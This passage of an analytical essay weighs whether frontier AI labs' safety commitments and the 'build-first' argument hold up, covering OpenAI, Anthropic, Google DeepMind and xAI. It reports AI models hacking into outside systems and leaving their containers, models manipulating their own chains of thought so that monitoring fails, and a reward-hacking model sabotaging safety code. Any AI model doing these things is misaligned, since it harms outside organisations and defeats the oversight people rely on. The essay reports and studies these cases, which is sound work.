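The clause is weak because OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. A company that believes it is the most responsible developer will seldom judge another safety-conscious enough to deserve its help. Desmarais reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. OpenAI now makes a looser, collective promise, saying it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

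But OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, and its agreements with two state attorneys general require it to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI, has asked the company to confirm that the promise still holds and to describe how it has prepared to keep it.

The pledge on computing power was easier to test, at least in principle. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team's share of its total computing power would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling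 for computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that it never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept the promise.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, at first at 100 times their investment. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The change removed the cap on returns and gave the nonprofit shares now worth close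 to $200 billion.

The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in exchange for allowing this. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain, is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee has some real power, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

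But the committee consists of part-time board members, and the campaign found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. By September 2026 Kolter was still the only director on the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring.

OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal with the restructuring. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces it to the filing for 2024, in which OpenAI replaced several lines with one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The removal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which didn't contain "safely" either.

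OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is more informative. OpenAI had promised in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to stop developing a model once it reached a critical level of capability in areas such as hacking, and to write the safeguards for that level before any model reached it. It had not written those safeguards when it designated a model called Astra as having critical hacking capability. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing, and said on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.

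OpenAI also missed a warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company's system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on those tests, and OpenAI realised only a week after the attack that its models were responsible. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems, after staff accidentally left them with access to the internet. The campaign judges OpenAI's incident the most serious.

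### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It was the first safety framework of its kind, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much damage they could do, and set out the security and safeguards each level required. If its models became too dangerous for the safeguards in place, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The conditions were public, and the promise bound the company whatever its rivals did, although Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy.

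The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The safeguards included filters that sometimes block customers' harmless questions about biology. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had made the security standard for that level easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

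Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to slow down or stop alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the main change as Anthropic no longer committing to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another company has already released one. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do, and publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

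Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests of dangerous capabilities were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than the company had hoped in 2023. A single company probably could not achieve some of the safeguards for the highest levels, such as security against the best-resourced states. And if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

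GovAI concluded that, on balance, being honest about these constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, though it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Mowshowitz was harsher. He argued that anything less than the industry-wide rules must be insufficient from Anthropic, because by its own account those rules describe what safety would require. He added that nothing in version 3 is a commitment.

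The last of Anthropic's reasons complicates its claim to be more responsible. That claim is most valuable in a close race, where a careless rival might otherwise win, but version 3 allows Anthropic to behave more like its rivals in those same conditions. Anthropic could still be the safer developer, since it may have better methods for training and monitoring its models, but outsiders can no longer point to a promise that it will stop when others don't.

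In his November essay, Amodei still says that "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed that it could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, which the 2023 policy had tried to specify in advance.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

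Google made a more public promise in June 2018, when it published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted those exclusions in February 2025. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika justified dropping the promise with a form of the build-first argument, saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

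Google DeepMind introduced a safety framework in May 2024 and has kept and expanded it. In the 2025 version, the company said that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic made its own policy more conditional a year later. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available several weeks before publishing any safety documentation for it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a transparency commitment it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said that it had tested the model and was meeting its commitments.

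xAI has the weakest record of the four. Musk incorporated it in March 2023, the month in which he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It began as a benefit corporation, but it had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was already accusing OpenAI in court of abandoning its mission. At Seoul, xAI promised to publish a safety framework. It produced a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline of May for a final version, and released one in August. In July it had launched its Grok 4 model without a safety report, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised. In January 2026 regulators in several countries opened investigations after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children.

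### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, asked what Anthropic had become and listed nine things that seemed to conflict with its stated aims. Amodei replied at length with his own list. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Four of Calvin's items are about the speed and scale of Anthropic's work. The company had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, and put massive amounts of computing into speeding up AI research, and Claude was leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Two more are about its rules: version 3 of the RSP, and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that places no binding limits on models used only inside the company.

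The other three concern politics. After Claude hacked into outsiders' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back. After the White House announced its AI accord with the companies in September, Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place." It also gave congressional offices a draft bill that would override parts of state AI law and, in Calvin's view, make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

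Amodei answered that the first four were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. He defended the changes to the rules as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them. He also argued that much of what Calvin criticised followed from Anthropic's long-held strategy, and that this strategy works better if the company is at the frontier.

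His own list covered choices that he said had helped safety and cost Anthropic money over roughly the same year:

- supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular
- putting strict biological safeguards on its models
- delaying the release of a model called Mythos
- publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- refusing the Pentagon's terms for military use
- supporting export controls on chips
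- declining to sell to Chinese-owned companies
- publishing long reports on its models and their risks
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Outsiders can confirm most of the events on both lists. The RSP and the compliance framework are public. Anthropic has since included the computing deals in its filing for a stock market listing, where the total is higher than Calvin's. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, acknowledged the draft bill and said the company would revise the part on state law. Cimino defended the standard for blocking a model as a protection against government abuse.

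The hacking incidents are harder to assess. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for its logs and for how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic provided neither, according to a 2 September letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026). Only Anthropic can say how much of its computing goes into speeding up AI research, or what it means for Claude to "lead" a task.

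The events Amodei cites are mostly public too, but he claims they were costly, and the costs are mostly private. Some also had commercial benefits. Export controls, for example, hold back Chinese competitors as well as authoritarian governments. The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* appeared on 11 June. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two of its models the next day. The timing does not show that the essay led to the order, because someone had also just broken through the guardrails on one of the models, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices had substantial costs, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decisions in several cases.

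The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence on either list, because another lab faced nearly the same choice at the same time. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed a deal with the department on 28 February. On 26 March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's action as illegal retaliation, according to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026). Anthropic took a large risk, but it also gained some users who boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will give up government business for a principle. It is less clear how differently the military ended up using AI, because OpenAI said that its own contract ruled out the same two uses.

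Dubach gives an older example. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, it offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach thinks Amodei could not have given up more to show that he was sincere. The refusal suggests that he wasn't simply seeking the most powerful post in the industry. But the offer wasn't very attractive, because OpenAI's staff were in revolt, and he already ran its main rival.

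### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders more detail to examine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed part of one in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had said that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing their own goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

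METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review counts partly in Anthropic's favour, because the company let an outside group see unflattering material and publish a critical verdict. But the low risk is weak evidence that Anthropic is the better developer. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, a careless company with equally capable models would be about as safe. The difference between the two companies would show only as their models grew more powerful.

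Comparisons between companies are cruder. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade them. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and they came before version 3 of the RSP and the attack on Hugging Face. Still, they fit the rest of the record, in which xAI is well behind and the other three are close together. The value of any one of those three therefore depends mostly on which rival would replace it.

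Some of Anthropic's critics would put it further ahead. CA23 (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026) considers the company's plan deeply flawed but calls its models "obviously less prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning they misbehave less in ordinary ways. A fairer comparison may soon be possible. OpenAI announced on 16 November that METR and three other organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*), and Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

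### Whether good intentions would last

Even a lab that is plainly the most responsible today might not be the most responsible when it builds AGI. Its founders may have left by then, and those who remain may have obligations they didn't have when they made their promises.

Anthropic's finances show how such obligations build up. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its $131 billion in cash. The commitments run over several years and the company is profitable, but a long pause would be far more expensive now than when it wrote the first RSP.

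In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei wants the law to slow down that same process. Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would let in embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic slowed some of its own work, which was somewhat more than he had expected.

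In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. The law requires an IPO filing to inform investors, so the number of words about their risks is poor evidence of what the company cares about. His stronger point is that no equivalent document exists for the public.

Anthropic has tried to protect its purpose from shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its board. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, chosen for their expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes after the listing, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration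 Statement* (2026), so ordinary investors can't vote the founders out. Some investors may value the shares less because of the company's public duty, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

These arrangements address pressure from shareholders' votes, but they leave the founders with much of the control. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees would then be voting on decisions that affect the value of their own shares. He also notes that the trust will effectively run the company only once enough founders have left, and its members seem to him suited to good governance rather than AI safety.

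OpenAI has already shown that formal control can mean little in practice. In November 2023 its nonprofit board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no shareholder could vote against the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them with shares they were about to sell, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Many of the employees may have thought the board was wrong, since it never explained itself clearly. But a board that can't survive a dispute with its staff would struggle to impose a pause that cost them a lot of money.

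Altman now says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that, afterwards, the nonprofit could still appoint and remove the company's directors and the safety committee could still stop a release.

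## "Safety work has to be done at the front": access, influence and the race to the top

The third premise of the build-first argument is that a lab at the frontier can do things for safety that nobody behind it can. Companies give four reasons. Researchers need access to the most capable models. They will need strong AI to help them align stronger AI. A lab that is ahead can pause to work on safety. A successful lab can also push its rivals, and eventually governments, towards higher standards.

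### What researchers can learn only inside a lab

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub 2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned" to him, but that he was still very worried about later ones. If the worst problems appear only as models become more capable, people who study older models will find them late.

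OpenAI reported a problem of this kind in September 2026. Its reasoning models work through a task in writing before answering, and the company's main safety check is to monitor this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could rely on this check less and less in its newest models, the Astra class. The models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing anything out. Someone studying a much weaker model would probably have missed these last two changes.

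Outsiders could not have made this discovery, partly because OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought from users since its first reasoning model. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid any pressure to train the reasoning to look good, because a model trained that way might learn to conceal its intentions. A secondary purpose was to stop rivals from copying the model through distillation. The main purpose is a good one, but insiders still owe some of their advantage to this secrecy.

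An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 also depended on material that the company had kept private. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding exercises that Anthropic had used for its commercial models. Outsiders could have trained a similar model, but they did not have those exercises. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had taught it. When the researchers had it work on code from a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

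That experiment built on a discovery from outside the frontier labs. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model trained only to write insecure code could start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI lets customers customise for a fee, and Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. On selected questions, GPT-4o gave malicious answers about 20% of the time and Qwen about 5%. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a security finding that also needed no special access. Researchers at the universities of Toronto and Cambridge, the Vector Institute and the software company ServiceNow built a prototype computer virus that sustains itself using freely available AI models.

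The outside researchers still depended on companies to build capable models, and the stronger of Betley's two models showed the larger effect. But the researchers did not need to work for a frontier lab or found one. For many questions, researchers at the front have a head start that lasts until a similar model becomes public. Outsiders may never be able to study a few others, such as how a model's raw reasoning changes during training, unless a company gives them access.

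Companies have begun to give some outside evaluators access. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. At about the same time, a member of Anthropic's safety team left to join METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. A researcher who gets access by competing therefore gives up some of the time and money that safety needs. An outside evaluator avoids that sacrifice but needs the company's permission and cannot decide how it trains the next model. Arrangements like METR's barely existed when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so the founders had more reason to think they needed their own lab than a founder would have today.

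### Using AI to align AI

OpenAI's plan for aligning very capable systems has long been to have AI do much of the research. In July 2023 its superalignment team set out to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability within four years and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Jan Leike discussed this plan in episode *24* of the AXRP podcast (2023). OpenAI kept the idea after it dissolved the team. The first of three priorities Pachocki listed in September 2026 is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment.

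He gave two reasons for thinking that safety needs stronger models. One is that nobody has a good theory of how the values a model learns in training carry over to new situations, and he doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. The other is that past advances in alignment came along with general progress in AI. Training models on human feedback made them both better behaved and more useful, and researchers could monitor chains of thought only once they had models that reasoned in words.

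One objection to using AI for alignment research is that the AI must already be trustworthy. A misaligned AI researcher could do poor work on purpose, or hide a flaw in the system it was helping to build. People can guard against some of this by repeating experiments and using computers to verify proofs. But alignment research also includes many arguments about how systems much smarter than people will behave, and these are hard to check because they can't be tested until such systems exist.

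Developers could proceed in small steps, with each generation of AI helping to align one that is only slightly more capable. Smaller steps are easier to check, but more of them are needed. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning its successor, and the chances are independent, the probability that ten in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The plan works much better if people can notice a failure and go back a step.

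Pachocki's own finding about monitoring weakens this plan. OpenAI would read its automated researcher's chains of thought to check whether it was honest, but chains of thought are becoming less reliable just as models become good enough to do research. He hopes to repair the method and combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activity. For now, people still do much of the work. In a separate post that month, OpenAI said that more than half of the successful tasks that took its research agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers handed over very little high-level planning, according to Fortune (2026). Lermen (2026) notes that Pachocki expects a fully automated research system by 2028, so this may not last long.

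Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, argues that an AI that can do alignment research looks very similar to one that can improve itself, so a lab that builds the first has more or less built the second. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives that a lower priority because it considers both self-improvement and automated alignment research urgent. He also says the company focuses on self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. However, Lermen cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

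Sam Bowman, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put less weight on AI helpers in *The Checklist*, a 2024 plan for what the company would have to get right. He expected people to do most of their part of the work before AI systems became transformative. Pachocki does not think the need for helpers justifies going as fast as possible. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A lab with a capable and fairly trustworthy AI researcher would do best to use it for as long as it could before building anything stronger.

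### How much time a lead buys

A lab that is further ahead could pause for longer. According to CA23, Anthropic's conduct suggests that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause and use its lead to do alignment research, and then go on to superintelligence.

CA23 rejects the plan, but Scott Alexander defends something similar as a fallback in *Against SURA* (2026). He would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that does not. He thinks they should start the pause at the last safe moment, when their models would be most useful for research. He calls this a dangerous plan with many details to get right, but finds it hard to think of a better one without a global pause. He objects to calls for careful companies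 to stop alone whatever happens next, because they would give up their lead for little or nothing.

Alexander's examples are leads of two and six months. Whether that is enough depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Amodei had a delay of a year or two in mind, and Lifland had many years in mind. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether the problem needs 10 to 30 years of research that people cannot speed up by working in parallel, and whether Anthropic is ready for a pause of that length. No company leads its competitors by anywhere near ten years.

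Current leads may be shorter than Alexander's two months. CA23 expects Anthropic's usable lead to be less than one month. This is a critic's estimate, and outsiders cannot check it properly because the companies use their strongest models privately before releasing them. But the releases come close together. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) complained that just over two weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown, OpenAI and Anthropic had both already released models that seemed to beat their own previous best.

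In November, Anthropic decided to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If CA23's estimate is right, the company was willing to risk more than its whole lead. If Anthropic expected to stay ahead anyway, its lead was probably longer than CA23 estimated. However, the delay applied to one training run, and the company's other research could continue.

A lead also shrinks as research speeds up. Suppose a rival is three months of work behind. If AI triples the speed of research at both companies, the rival needs one month to catch up. With the same AI help, the leader's alignment researchers might do three months of work in that month, but they would gain much less on anything that has to happen in sequence, such as training a model, watching how it behaves and trying again.

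The length of a useful pause depends more on who takes part than on how fast the leader has advanced. A company that is a month ahead of an equally careful rival can stop for a month. If both stop, they can wait until a third company catches up, which may take much longer. Racing to widen the gap between the first two would add little to the pause and could make it harder for them to agree to one.

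### Raising the standard for rivals

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he said the company can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing how to build the technology responsibly. He said he had learned repeatedly that this works far better for a company at the frontier.

The main example of a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tie stronger safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability.

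Anthropic was one of several influences on OpenAI and Google. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea of safety frameworks and was urging every frontier company to adopt one. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Google DeepMind released its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce one. OpenAI and Google would therefore probably have published something even without Anthropic, but its example showed them that a direct competitor could make such promises and still sell its models. Anthropic probably influenced what the frameworks contained more than whether they were published. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, agrees that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

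Amodei gave another example to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. Anthropic had invested for years in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, before the research had any commercial use, and he said other companies then started investing in it too. Credit is hard to assign here too, because Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, previously led it at OpenAI.

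The cause is clearer with embedded evaluators, because Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit them on the day Amodei made it. He might have ignored the same proposal from a company that was no threat to OpenAI.

Anthropic has also tried to turn voluntary standards into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in the law and argued for a stronger version. The company backed a state law because Congress was moving too slowly, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Earlier that year, it had opposed a White House-backed ten-year ban on state AI laws as "too blunt", Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports. Soon afterwards, the company was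 accused of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear.

California's legislature would probably have tried to regulate AI anyway. In 2024 it passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Anthropic supported only with reservations and Newsom vetoed. The frameworks made the second attempt easier, because the new bill mostly required companies to do what they already said they were doing. A frontier developer's endorsement also made it harder for opponents to argue that no company could comply. This is an advantage of being a frontier developer, since an endorsement from a research institute, which would not have to comply with the law, would have carried less weight.

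Anthropic also moved first when the companies began to loosen their standards. In October 2024 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that some of its measures might depend on other developers, OpenAI added a clause like Anthropic's that April, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if others did not in 2026. The companies may have been copying one another, or they may all have been responding to tougher competition. We can't tell which from the dates alone, just as we can't tell from them who caused the original frameworks to spread. Anyone who credits Anthropic with that spread because it came first should also accept that its retreats may have had some influence.

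Loosening may even spread more easily than tightening, because a company needs a reason to take on an expensive safeguard, such as public pressure or customer demand, whereas dropping one saves money. SB 53 holds a developer to its current framework but lets it weaken that framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Pachocki argues that promises like OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's should instead become safety standards that a wide range of developers must meet before they continue, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them.

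Some critics think the companies have been spreading the wrong standard. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic's policy has from the start focused on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now, such as ordinary errors. If she is right, rival policies copied from Anthropic's also give present harms too little attention.

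### "You can't do safety from second place"

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic made its boldest claim about the value of being ahead. On 29 September, President Trump hosted industry leaders at the White House, where six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed his accord on AI. The one-page document called for four layers of controls and auditing, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and "police yourselves". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, likewise describes the commitments as voluntary. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

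Afterwards Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The quotation comes from Calvin's list, which omits the speaker's name and the rest of the statement. The speaker might have been talking about the United States and China, or might have gone on to qualify the claim. Either way, the timing was awkward, because Amodei had called for slower progress only 17 days before.

Taken literally, the remark rules out almost any slowdown. If a company can do safety work only while it is first, then whatever threatens its position also threatens safety. It should not pause when a rival is close behind, because the rival might pass it, or when it is behind, because it must first catch up. Only a company with a comfortable lead could stop, and every other company could use the same reasoning to justify preventing such a lead. Companies could still agree to slow down together, but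 each would have to be confident that the agreement would not deprive it of first place, which only one of them can hold.

Anthropic also seems to have once believed the opposite. In a podcast interview that rahulxyz quotes, Amodei said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than other organisations. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The post says Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Amodei's comment that experience taught him the value of being at the frontier may explain the change. But it does not show that the earlier plan was impossible. Anthropic did much influential safety research,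 including its first scaling policy, before it had the leading model.

Other critics made the same complaint about Anthropic's conduct in general. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) reports that on 18 November, as the company prepared to sell shares, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published a statement that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The next day, Nate Soares took a more moderate line in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He was unsure whether it was moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do it more safely than the competition, but he was confident that anyone who chose to do so had an even greater duty to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary.

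In his reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the remark better. He kept the idea behind it but put it more carefully, saying that a race to the top works much better for a company "at the frontier". Several companies can be at the frontier at once, so a company that only needs to be one of them can let a rival pass it for a few months and still have customers, access to the White House and capable models to study.

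## What one more competitor does to the race

A lab that joins the frontier to make it safer also adds a competitor to the race. The fourth premise of the build-first argument is that the harm from this added competition is smaller than the gain in safety. A short calculation shows how large that harm can be before it cancels the gain.

### The break-even condition

Let r be the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds AGI first, and s the risk if the new lab does. Let p be the new lab's chance of being first. Let d be the risk that the new lab's entry adds, whoever wins, by speeding up the race and leaving everyone less time to prepare.

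If the founders stay out, the risk is r. If they join, it is ps + (1 − p)r + d. Joining helps only if the second figure is lower, which simplifies to:

p(r − s) > d

Suppose that r is 20%, s is 12% and p is 30%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The left side is then 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 percentage points. If the lab's entry adds one point of risk, total risk falls from 20% to 18.6%. If it adds three points, total risk rises to 20.6%, and the world would have been safer without the lab.

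The allowance of 2.4 points depends heavily on each guess. If the lab's chance of winning is only 10%, the allowance falls to 0.8 points. If the lab's own AGI would carry a risk of 18% instead of 12%, it falls to 0.6. If the rival is more dangerous, with r at 30%, it rises to 5.4.

Founders usually argue about r − s, the difference between themselves and the rival they fear. But they get that benefit only if they win, and their lab speeds up the race even if it loses. As the third premise says, a lab can also do some good without winning. If its published safety work lowers its rivals' risk by one point, overall risk falls by another 0.7 points in this example, because a rival wins 70% of the time. But if the founders take the most careful staff from an existing lab and the risk there rises by one point, overall risk rises by the same 0.7 points.

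*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* asks what difference it makes whether OpenAI's AI or Anthropic's kills everyone. Anthropic claims that its AI would be less likely to do so. The question has more force for someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that nobody can yet build a superintelligence safely. If r is 99% and s is 97%, the allowance is only 0.6 points, and joining the race mainly makes the catastrophe happen sooner.

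### How teams trade safety for speed

So far r and s have been fixed, but competition can change both. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this happens when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions.

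Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

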